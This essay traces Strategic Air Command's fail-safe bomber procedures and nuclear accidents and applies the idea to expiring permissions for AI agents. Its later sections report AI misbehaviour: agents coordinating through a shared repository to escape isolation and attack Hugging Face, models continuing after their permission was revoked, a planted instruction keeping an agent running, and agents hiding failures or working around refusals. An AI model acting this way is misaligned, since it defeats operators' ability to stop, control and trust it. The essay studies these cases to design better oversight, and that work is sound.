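SAC's routine Foxtrot messages to bombers also resembled real orders, but the crew's codes gave some protection against a random fault. NORAD afterwards added error-detecting codes and a display of its outgoing messages, and removed the missile count from its own routine message. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. SAC changed this rule so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors.

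Doubtful warnings were common. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. If SAC had launched its bombers each time, it would have put armed aircraft in the air about twice a week. Only four alarms went as far as a threat assessment conference. In one, on 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon had mistaken a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. According to a Pentagon background note published by the National Security Archive, SAC alerted crews or started engines on only a few occasions.

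### Airborne alert

SAC also flew armed bombers on airborne alert without waiting for any warning, so that some would survive if missiles hit their bases.

Head Start, the first airborne alert trial, ran from 15 September to 15 December 1958. Bombers from Loring in Maine flew over Canada and Greenland and refuelled in the air. In its film about the trial, the Air Force calls it a success, but Burr found that Air Force leaders had doubts and sent SAC's first report back to be redone. In the final report, SAC concluded that airborne alert was feasible, but it had not established how many flights it could sustain or how much the flying would wear out its B-52s.

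Officials already knew the flights could be dangerous. One B-52 caught fire at Loring in June 1958, and another crashed near the base in early September. John McCone, an atomic energy commissioner, wanted the trial confined to Loring, so that a crash on take-off or landing could scatter radioactive material at only one base.

SAC had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert sorties by 1961. In November that year it began Chrome Dome, the best known of its airborne alert programmes, which sent out 12 bombers a day. Some flew around Canada, and others crossed the Atlantic to the Mediterranean. Two of the 12 kept watch on the radar station at Thule. If SAC lost contact with the station again, a crew overhead could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar or only the telephone lines had failed.

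The largest test came during the Cuban missile crisis, when Power raised the airborne alert to an eighth of the bomber force on 22 October 1962. SAC launched 66 B-52s a day at first and 75 a day by 5 November. The flights continued until 21 November, with 2,088 sorties totalling 41,168 hours, an average of almost 20 hours each. Over those 30 days, about 57 bombers were in the air at any moment. At the peak, about 65 were close enough and had enough fuel to reach their targets.

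None of these flights ended in a serious accident, and President Kennedy gave Power a plaque for the airborne alert's perfect safety record. But Air Force Global Strike Command records that a SAC reconnaissance aircraft supporting flights over Cuba crashed on take-off in Florida on 11 November, killing its crew of three, and that there had been earlier casualties in the crisis.

A month without a crash is weak evidence that airborne alert was safe. If one sortie in 5,000 ended in a crash, SAC would have had a 66 per cent chance of flying that month's 2,088 sorties without one. But at 12 sorties a day, the same rate would produce a crash about every 14 months.

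### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 18 January 1961 SAC won permission to announce that its B-52s were flying airborne alert, provided that it called the flights training. Six days later one of them broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, carrying two 3.8-megaton bombs. When it met a tanker to refuel around midnight, the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The bomber lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in three minutes and went out of control on its way back to base. Three of the eight men aboard died.

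One bomb behaved almost as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. It twisted as it left its rack, which pulled out the safety pins that the crew would normally have had to remove. Its parachute opened, its timer ran for the full 42 seconds, and the switch in its nose closed when it hit the ground. One other switch, still set to "safe", kept it from exploding. The second bomb fell without a parachute and sank so deep into a muddy field that the Air Force never recovered all of it.

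In 1969 the accident was reviewed by Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, which was responsible for the bombs' safety engineering. He thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have moved the last switch to "arm". Another Sandia engineer later counted more than thirty incidents in which switches of this kind had operated by accident. A third said that people could conclude either that the bomb had worked exactly as designed or that only one switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

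On 17 January 1966 a B-52 and its tanker collided while refuelling near the coast of Spain, killing seven men. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four bombs went off near the village of Palomares and scattered radioactive material. American crews removed 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and the search for the last bomb extended out to sea.

The bomber that crashed at Thule in January 1968 was one of those SAC used to watch the radar station. Its mission was secret, according to the National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”*. The crew attempted an emergency landing at the base, but the aircraft crashed and burned on the ice of a nearby bay with four bombs aboard. Radioactive debris contaminated Danish territory. The United States had never asked the Danish government for permission to make the flights.

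The Strategic Air Command history says its alert operations ran "without incident" until Palomares. This description leaves out the crashes of two B-52s carrying nuclear weapons, one at Goldsboro and the other a few weeks later near Yuba City, California.

Positive control did not fail in any of these crashes, since no crew attacked without an order or misunderstood one. The turn-back rule limited where a crew could take its bombs, but it could not prevent a leaking wing or a collision. A crew that obeyed it still had to fly for many hours and refuel in the air. Refuelling gave the bombers time to wait, which most of the ground alert force had lacked in 1958, but the accidents at Goldsboro and Palomares both began when a bomber met a tanker to refuel.

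SAC could make an accidental nuclear explosion less likely by redesigning the bombs or flying fewer of them, but not by improving its radios or adopting a stricter go-code. Those measures would not have prevented the radioactive contamination at Palomares and Thule either, because the bombers involved were flying as SAC had ordered.

### How the flights looked from Moscow

In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the United Nations Security Council about nuclear-armed American bombers flying towards its territory. Time accused the Kremlin of basing its campaign on a news agency executive's account of an imaginary SAC flight. The United States based its denial on the claim that no bomber had reached its fail-safe point in an emergency scramble. This answered only part of the complaint, because Soviet leaders could reasonably have objected to armed bombers setting out towards them, whether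 or not the crews later turned round.

A few weeks later the National Security Council discussed how Moscow would react to a launch under positive control. The Joint Chiefs expected no reaction, because they thought the Soviet Union would not recognise the launch for what it was. But Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, said that each side would have some intelligence of the other's flights before the aircraft came within radar range, and he admitted "a certain risk". When an official asked whether the Central Intelligence Agency should prepare an estimate of the likely Soviet reaction, its director, Allen Dulles, said this was unnecessary.

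The Joint Chiefs' view is hard to reconcile with an earlier use of the bombers. According to Time, the United States put SAC crews in the air during the Suez crisis of 1956 so that they would show up on Soviet radar. Planners could choose routes that were easier or harder to detect. But once they used launches as a threat, they could not be sure that Soviet officers would see the next one as a precaution.

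The council also considered what would happen if the Soviet Union adopted the same procedure. Quarles expected it to keep its bombers away from American radar, as SAC kept its own away from Soviet radar. The danger was that each side might respond to the other's launch. If SAC launched its bombers on a false alarm, the Soviet Union could detect them through its intelligence and send up its own bombers as a precaution. American officers still checking the original alarm would then learn that Soviet bombers really were on their way, just as the president was deciding whether to send the go-code.

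If both bomber forces turn back by default, neither attacks unless a leader orders it. But each leader would be watching a force that looked much like an attack and could not know that its crews had instructions to turn back. The rule protected the Soviet Union from an American communications failure, but it reassured Soviet leaders only if they knew about it and believed the crews would obey.

The false alarm of November 1979 raised similar worries. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly disturbed by press reports that nobody had informed top American leaders at the time. Carter's officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought the reply insulting and complained of complacency about false alerts.

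After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and set off a "chain reaction". A defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet system had safeguards as good as the American ones.

### Sagan and the defenders of the record

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, studied SAC's accidents and false alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and in which trouble spreads faster than people can understand it. Backups do not always help, because they add parts that can fail and new ways for failures to combine.

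Sagan's most telling example is the bomber that SAC sent over Thule so that a broken telephone line would not look like an attack. But the aircraft carried nuclear bombs past the one place whose destruction SAC would take as a sign of war. If a bomb had exploded in the crash, SAC could have lost the radar and the bomber at the same moment, while detectors near the base registered a nuclear explosion. All three sources, which were supposed to check one another, would have falsely indicated an attack.

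A milder version of this may have occurred. Wentworth reports a friend's recollection that the bomber hit a cable for the nuclear-explosion alarm, and that SAC went on heightened alert because it believed for a time that a nuclear bomb had struck Thule. This second-hand story would need support from SAC's records.

The alarms of June 1980 fit Sagan's argument well. NORAD's circuit-check message, meant to reveal broken lines, became the source of the false warnings. NORAD's attempt to find the fault set off a second alert. The dead lines of 1961 are a simpler case, because the backups failed to give the protection SAC had counted on but created no new danger.

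Others read the same record as a success. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had "worked properly" in June 1980, because people recognised the errors and prevented any irrevocable step. They defended SAC's decision to start the engines, since crews would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and would have needed several further orders before launching an attack of their own. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter to expect more false alerts, but told him there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to irretrievable action. A commentator at Warrior Maven says claims that the alarms nearly started a nuclear war are greatly exaggerated, and notes that no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference, the level that would bring in the president.

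The defenders have the better case on how close the United States came to war in June 1980. SAC's bombers had not taken off, and nobody had begun to prepare a go-code. Even if SAC had launched the bombers, they would have turned back without one. Brown's "no chance" is harder to accept, because he was relying on people to catch the computers' mistakes, and those people worked from checklists and screens that could also mislead them. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called the more senior conference after everyone had concluded that the data were false, which sent a command aircraft into the air.

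Sagan also argued that the same errors might have turned out worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officers would have been more willing to believe them. The 1979 warning supports his argument, since it came during a calm period, which made it easier to doubt. The 1961 alarm counts somewhat against it, because it came at the height of the Berlin crisis and Power still kept his bombers on the ground. But Power's lines came back after four minutes, and nobody knows what he would have ordered if they had been out for fifteen.

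## How permission to continue can be made to expire for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by editing files, sending email or placing orders. A *delegated agent* acts with authority that a person or another agent has given it, and it may pass some of that authority on to other agents. One request can therefore start dozens of agents, and the person who made it may not know that most of them exist.

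Shutting down an agent does not necessarily stop the subagents it started. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 subagents to repair a company's software. The assistant begins to produce faulty code, and the operator shuts it down. But each subagent has its own access token, valid for an hour, so the subagents keep changing and releasing code until their tokens expire.

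An operator could use *revocation*, which means cancelling a permission before it expires. Revocation is continue by default, because an agent that the cancellation does not affect carries on. Under stop by default, the permission expires unless someone renews it. A bomber crew needed only one go-code to fly past the fail-safe point, and after that only a recall could stop it. A software agent can be required to prove its permission again before every action, so it can have a new fail-safe point every minute.

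Most of the designs researchers published in 2025 and 2026 for making an AI agent's permission expire are proposals, tested in simulations or on the researchers' own small systems. Some evidence also comes from software already in use, mainly about how its existing controls fail.

### What goes into a credential

A credential is the data an agent presents to show that it may do something. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the usual kind as a secret that works for anyone who holds it, is easy to copy, and permits far more than the task requires. The paper proposes replacing it with a limited mandate that a person signs using a key kept in hardware.

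*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) represents a delegation as a signed record of who issued it, which agent it is for, which tool the agent may use, within what limits, and when the permission expires. For example, a finance manager might let one agent pay one supplier's invoices, up to 500 pounds in total, until five past two. The manager is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the agent acts.

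The issuer signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered it. A service that holds only the public key cannot forge a signed record, whereas bomber crews that shared the same codes could have used them to forge an order.

A valid signature does not show that the agent still works as the issuer expected. Goswami (2025) points out in *Agentic JWT* that OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, assumes that the program behaves predictably. A language model may not, especially if it reads text planted to mislead it. According to Deochake, Goswami's design ties an agent's identity to a digital fingerprint of its configuration but still relies on expiry to end the agent's permission.

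Keeping an agent's identity separate from its permissions lets an operator suspend the agent without erasing the record of what it did. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a lasting record of each agent's owner, model, tools and right to create subagents, while granting the agent narrow, short-lived permissions.

### Leases and heartbeats

A *lease* is permission that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a design in which tokens last about five minutes. An agent still working when its token expires has to request another, and if the request fails, its permission ends. The operator does not have to find the agent or send it anything. Each renewal adds a short delay.

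Leases are well established in other software. Deochake mentions Chubby and ZooKeeper, two services that coordinate large groups of computers, as examples. Using leases to control a whole hierarchy of agents is a newer idea.

A *heartbeat* is a regular signal whose absence is a reason to stop. In Deochake's design, a parent agent signs a short message every 10 seconds, and each of its subagents attaches the latest one to every request it makes. The service that receives the request then checks four things:

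1. The heartbeat comes from the current ten-second period or one of the three before it.
2. The parent's signature on it is valid.
3. The subagent's credential belongs to that parent.
4. The subagent has signed this particular request.

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key to make these checks, so it can make them even if it has lost contact with every other system. When the operator shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop, and the last one expires within 40 seconds. SAC's Foxtrot messages also arrived regularly, but they showed only that a link worked and gave no permission.

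Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, measured delays of up to 39.2 seconds. In another test, Deochake ran five agents on a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, in a closed environment and then stopped the agent directing them. Agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats and a 20-second limit, the agents made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and then none.

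Those 48 calls matter because a fast agent can do a lot of damage in 12 seconds. Deochake's claim of a 90-fold improvement also relies on a favourable comparison between the 40-second limit and a one-hour token. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

Expiry also depends on accurate clocks. A service whose clock is 30 seconds slow may accept an old heartbeat for up to 70 seconds, while one whose clock is fast will reject heartbeats that are still valid. Heartbeats give no protection if someone steals the parent's signing key, so Deochake assumes that secure hardware guards the key.

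### Four levels of agents

Leases can add up when agents pass work down a chain. Suppose that there are four levels of agents, that every lease lasts 60 seconds, and that the operator renews the root agent's lease for the last time at second 0. The root agent can still issue a lease to the second level just before second 60. If that lease runs its full length, the second agent has permission until second 120, and just before then it can issue a lease to the third. The latest times at which each agent can still hold permission are:

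| Level | Each lease runs its full length | No lease may outlast its parent's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 2 | 120 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 3 | 180 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 4 | 240 seconds | 60 seconds |

With *n* levels and leases of length *L*, the operator may have to wait *n* × *L* for the last agent to stop. If no lease may outlast its parent's, the wait is at most *L*, however many levels there are.

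This cap makes the timing of renewals more important. Suppose the operator renews the root's lease every 20 seconds, and each agent below asks its parent for a new lease every 20 seconds on its own timetable. An agent that asks just before its parent's renewal gets a lease that is already 20 seconds old. If this happens at all three handovers, the fourth agent gets a lease that is about to expire and spends most of its time without permission. Agents can avoid this by passing each renewal down as soon as it arrives.

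Deochake's printed procedure checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat, so it does not impose such a cap. If the root stopped signing, an agent at the second level could keep signing heartbeats for the agents below it, since it needs only its own key and a clock. To end everyone's permission at once, the service would have to check the whole chain, or every agent would have to stop signing as soon as the root did.

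Even so, the design worked in Deochake's test of the deepest hierarchy, which had 49 agents on four levels. When the root stopped, services refused the other 48 within the 20-second limit. The bottom level lost access after at most 15.4 seconds, slightly sooner than the levels above it. If each level had kept signing until its own permission lapsed, the bottom level would have lost access much later. The test must therefore have stopped the heartbeats on every level together, or checked more than the printed procedure does.

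### When renewals get lost

Short leases end stray work sooner, but they also stop agents that should have continued. Suppose an agent tries to renew its 60-second lease every 15 seconds, so that it has three chances before the lease runs out, and each attempt fails independently 5 per cent of the time. All three fail with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But each agent makes 240 attempts an hour, so in a group of 100 such agents, about three would stop wrongly every hour.

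A two-minute lease would allow seven attempts and make such accidents extremely rare, but stray agents could work for up to two minutes. Under either lease, a three-minute failure of the server that issues renewals would stop every agent at once. A lapse near the top of a hierarchy also does more harm than one at the bottom. In Deochake's group of 49, each second-level agent had an average of 15 agents below it, which would all have stopped if its lease had lapsed.

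Deochake simulated 100 agents over 100 heartbeats, with the 40-second limit. When 10 per cent of heartbeats were lost at random, services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests. An agent that has been running for a while has to miss four heartbeats in a row before a service refuses it, which should happen only 0.01 per cent of the time. Most of the other refusals probably came from agents that missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use. I estimate that such refusals in the first few periods would add about 0.11 percentage points.

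Supplying agents with some heartbeats in advance cut the rate of wrong refusals to 0.01 per cent, but this also lets an agent keep working for longer after its parent stops. Sending every heartbeat by two routes cut wrong refusals just as much in the simulation, which assumed that the routes failed independently. As with SAC's radio links, a second route helps much less if the same fault can cut both.

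### Narrower authority at each handover

An agent should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe a test system that enforces this with a simple rule:

Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent)

A subagent may take an action only if the administrator allows it to and its parent may take that action too. If the parent may read and change a folder, but the administrator lets the subagent only read files, the subagent can read that folder and nothing else. Agents in this system never hold the passwords for outside services. They send each action to a program on their own machine, which checks it and ends any task that exceeds its lease, deadline or quota.

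Checking each subagent separately is not enough. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider an agent that may spend 100 units and replaces itself with two modified copies. If each copy inherits the full limit, both can obey their own rule and still spend 200 together, so the copies must share the original budget. Copies can also combine their permissions to do harm. For example, one that may read confidential data could pass it to another that may send messages outside the company. Zhu and Wang want the service to check the combined action against a single grant, so that two partial permissions do not add up to a new one.

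Broad access can defeat an attempt to keep agents apart, as happened in July 2026. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents legitimately held credentials for a shared software repository, and they used it as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days new agents had built another board. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ending the first agents' permission would not have prevented this if their successors received the same access.

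### A fresh check before each action

An agent may carry out an action long after it was approved. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of the agent's permission and then waits in a queue. Before the order reaches the market, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, and the permission moves to version 42. A program compares the version numbers just before the order would be sent, refuses the old order and requires a new approval. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

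The problem also occurs in products that people use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts it depended on had changed.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check permission and carry out the action in one indivisible step. The agent presents a grant that expires and works only once, and the service uses it up as it makes the change. Because a cancellation cannot take effect between the check and the change, it either comes before the action and prevents it or comes too late.

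Santos-Grueiro also tested whether language models would stop on their own after losing permission. With timely notice, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without notice, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. Relying on an agent to notice for itself that its permission has ended is therefore a poor safeguard.

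For this reason, the designs leave the final refusal to the service the agent is trying to use, such as a bank or code repository. SAC depended on a crew to turn its own aircraft round, but a service that refuses any request without current proof does not need the agent's cooperation, much as a coded lock disables a bomb whatever the crew wants. In one of Deochake's tests, a planted instruction caused an agent to carry on after its parent had been shut down. When the only defence was rules in the agent's own software, 20 tool calls succeeded. When the service required a fresh heartbeat, all ten of the agent's attempts failed.

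### What revocation has to reach

Revocation can be faster than expiry because an operator does not have to wait for a lease to run out. But it has to reach every place that might still accept the old permission, and the operator may not know whether it has.

Liu and colleagues built a test system with eight gateways, programs that stand between agents and their tools. Two relay stations each served four gateways. When the researchers cancelled a permission, both stations confirmed that they had received and stored the cancellation, but one could not pass it on because the researchers had blocked its connection to its gateways. Those four gateways then carried out 112 of the 225 test calls, although every confirmation the sender received indicated success.

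The researchers chose in advance which gateways to cut off, so the 112 calls don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that a cancellation can be confirmed without stopping anything. In a further test, an agent that chose its own actions made 145 changes after the failed cancellation and none when the cancellation reached every gateway. A lease would have limited the damage, because even a gateway that never received the cancellation would have refused the permission once it expired.

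It can also be hard to work out which agents should stop. Suppose agents A and B have both given work to agent C, and the operator cancels only A's delegation. C should be able to keep working for B. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) show in *VERA* that cancelling everything below A would wrongly stop C, while a cancellation limited to one company's agents could miss subagents at another. Their rule is to stop exactly those agents that no longer have a valid chain of delegation back to a trusted source.

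The rule has to consider several cancellations together. If the operator withdraws both A's and B's delegations, but the software checks each as though the other were still in force, it finds another source of authority for C both times and lets C continue. When the researchers replayed recorded agent workflows, the rule let the shared agent continue in all 320 cases where it still had another valid source. They did not try to solve the problem of delivering the cancellations. Leases avoid much of this calculation, since C can use B's lease for B's work after A's has expired.

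Permission is hardest to revoke when agents work across companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, notes that an organisation can control a whole system by itself only if it governs every agent in it. It loses that control when its agents deal with those of other organisations or operate on the open internet. Permission that expires can lapse without the operator contacting anyone, provided the other organisations' services check for proof that it is current.

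### Stop commands in existing software

Developers usually build agents with a *framework*, a ready-made kit that includes commands to pause the agent, cancel it or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these commands in six widely used frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan's small test programs used no language model, so any failure came from the framework.

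Five of the six can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, a second action scheduled in the same step ran while the person was still deciding, so a refusal came too late to stop it. CrewAI asks for a person's comments only after a tool has run. In a larger test, Khan ran 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the pause ran during it, but none of the 694 due later did.

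Cancellation was also unreliable. In every framework, at least one kind of tool could finish after the framework had reported it cancelled. Time limits varied more. In some frameworks an action took effect after its time limit had passed, while the OpenAI Agents SDK did not allow a time limit on a tool it could not interrupt. That is a sensible design, because such a limit would lead users to expect a stop that the software cannot deliver.

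These faults matter only if agents trigger them. When Khan connected real language models to unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead despite the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. But Khan had designed the tasks to allow this. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which avoided the problem. Some of the faults do occur in practice, as users had publicly reported 13 incidents involving cancelled or repeated actions.

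Khan also tested Temporal, a system that companies use to run long tasks reliably. A task that sent regular heartbeats to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped. The same task without heartbeats finished its work after the cancellation, because Temporal delivers cancellations only in response to heartbeats. Temporal's documentation explains this, but if a developer left out the heartbeats, the cancel command would not stop the task.

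Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that must approve every action before it takes effect. It blocked all the failures Khan had measured and added about a thousandth of a second to each change. Like the other designs, it protects only against actions that pass through it.

### Work already under way

Ending an agent's permission does not recall what it has already sent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that puts a job in another company's queue and makes a reservation there. The operator then successfully cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's program close. But the job is still in the queue, and a program at the other company can later turn the reservation into a purchase.

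A job can still run after the agent's lease expires because many services check permission only when they accept the job. The job may also have its own permissions or be scheduled for a set time. An expired lease prevents the agent from submitting more jobs, but it stops an earlier one only if the service checks the lease again before running it.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, which used no outside services, neither cancelling a task nor withdrawing permission at its source prevented an action that was already scheduled. The action failed only when the service that would carry it out had also received an instruction to refuse the old permission.

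In *When Does Authorization End?* (2026), Santos-Grueiro found a similar gap in Kafka, a system many companies use to pass messages between programs. A check could correctly show that a permission had ended while work that had passed an earlier check had not yet been recorded. The solution was to refuse new uses of the permission and wait for the earlier work to finish before treating the permission as over. Unrelated work could continue in the meantime.

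Much of the harm may still be preventable when an operator discovers a problem. Zhan and colleagues tested a smart-home assistant that had read a faulty schedule. When the alarm came, the assistant had typically sent seven wrong commands to a lamp and had 13 more to send. Blocking the source of the schedule did not prevent those 13, because the assistant had already read it. Across seven other test workflows, 76 harmful actions could still be prevented, and agents had issued only one of them. A check before each action could have stopped the other 75, provided the service had instructions to refuse them.

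An operator also needs to know when the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang's system reports one of three results: the old permission can cause no further actions, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. If a service does not reply, the evidence remains insufficient however long the operator waits, because silence does not show that the agent's earlier requests have stopped. Silence is still a good reason for the agent itself to stop.

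## Whether stopping by default suits delegated AI agents

SAC could let silence mean "turn back" because of how its bombers worked. AI agents work differently, so the same design suits some of them better than others. The bomber case suggests five conditions to check:

1. There is a reversible stretch before the irreversible act. SAC's crews flew for hours before they reached the fail-safe point.
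2. There is a safe state to stop in. A bomber could go home, provided it had the fuel.
3. The recipient cannot produce the signal to continue. Crews waited for a message from headquarters, although they carried matching codes on board.
4. Someone decides afresh before sending the signal. SAC was to send the go-code only after the president, or a commander acting for him, had decided to attack.
5. Enforcement does not rest on the recipient's goodwill. SAC's bombers largely lacked this, because little except the crew's discipline kept an armed bomber from going on.

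### The reversible stretch

Bombers flew known routes to their targets, so SAC could set a line well short of the target that crews were not to cross without a further order. Such a line is harder to place for a coding agent, because its first command may be irreversible, or it may never issue an irreversible command at all.

Some developers use a folder as a similar boundary. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, may freely read files and edit those in the user's project, because version control keeps the earlier versions. A second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks most other actions, such as running commands or starting subagents.

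It can be hard to tell which actions cross the line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a command to run a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

Developers can keep an agent's work reversible for longer by having it work on a copy or write drafts for someone else to send. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes building similar caution into the agent's goals by penalizing any first move that permanently removes later options. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action. These measures don't help much once the agent has to send an email or make a payment.

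### A safe state to stop in

In *Corrigibility* (2015), an early paper on shutting down AI systems, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is ordered to stop while constructing a building. Stopping the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down could keep parts of the agent running for days. Software agents face smaller versions of this problem. One that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave some in the old database and some in the new.

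The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". But Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the rules rarely settle what counts as a safe state. Even pressing the emergency button on an escalator without cause can injure riders.

Stopping an agent can also have side effects. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that it may trigger further activity. For instance, a program that automatically restarts failed agents would undo the stop. The paper also warns that incomplete records may lead an operator to interrupt unrelated tasks.

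Just as a bomber needed spare fuel to get home, an agent needs some remaining permission to stop safely. If all its permissions lapse together, it cannot restore the last saved version or release a file it has locked. The operator could therefore grant a second, narrower lease that lasts slightly longer and covers only the clean-up. This lease must also expire, or the agent could keep working indefinitely in the name of clean-up. If no clean-up would make stopping safe, as with machinery that must keep running, stopping by default is the wrong design unless a person or a simpler system can take over.

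### A signal the agent cannot produce

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if the agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. European payment rules already work this way. The code a customer enters must be tied to one amount and one payee, and changing either invalidates it.

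Many agents ask for approval in their own words, so the person approves a description that may not match the action. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. When a separate program wrote the description from the action itself, the models caught 98 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 30 per cent without this safeguard. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

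According to Anthropic, a subagent in Claude Code receives the parent agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so every task looks fully authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the parent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's request.

The signed heartbeats in Deochake's design have a similar limit. A subagent cannot forge its parent's heartbeat, but the parent produces it without anyone's approval. The design meets this condition for the top-level agent only if a person or an independent program controls that agent's renewal.

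### Approval by habit

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier account of the classifier put the figure at 93 per cent. These figures alone do not show that users are careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the requests with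 its own classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

People also turn off approval requests, which makes the agent continue by default instead of stopping. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. In the study of 290 file reports, user review contributed to 105, and in 80 of these the user had chosen to approve everything automatically. In 31 of the 105, including some of those 80, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it.

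*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A reviewer who gets five questions a day from a guard may answer each carefully, but one who gets 500 learns to keep clicking "approve". Anthropic research cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) found that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They seem to be moving towards letting agents continue by default and issuing the recall themselves.

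One person could not approve every renewal when many agents hold short leases. A hundred agents with one-minute leases need 6,000 renewals an hour. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take about 17 people working without a break. Programs therefore have to grant most renewals, and a renewal granted this way may show only that the program is still running.

The remedy is to ask people less often, about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of them probably just want a different plan, but they are evidently reading the plans. A person could approve the plan and each irreversible step, while a program renews the lease between approvals and stops renewing it if its checks fail. This is closer to positive control, in which each crew waited for one decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) formally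 studies the same choice of when to use limited human oversight.

### Enforcement outside the agent

Outside services can refuse an AI agent's requests, which is a safeguard bombers don't have. Agents need this safeguard, since *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that they look for another route after a refusal. One practitioner refused several requests and then could not tell whether the agent's new approach respected the limit.

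Operators also cannot count on agents to report their own failures. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 11 language models and found that the agents typically hid failures from the user. Some guessed results or made up files they could not obtain. Changing the agents' instructions reduced this behavior only slightly.

Claude Code combines instructions to the agent with a limit that the agent does not control. When the classifier blocks an action, the software tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended and there is no one to ask, the software ends the run.

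### Why letting permission lapse is attractive

The design's greatest strength is that it works when the operator cannot reach the agents or does not know where they are. To shut down an agent and everything it has started, a controller of the kind *Safe AI Evaluation* describes must find and cancel the related work, disable scheduled tasks, revoke access and then check for anything still running. This depends on complete records that the agents cannot alter.

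Expiry needs no such list, so it also stops subagents the operator has lost track of, as long as every service checks their leases and nobody renews them.

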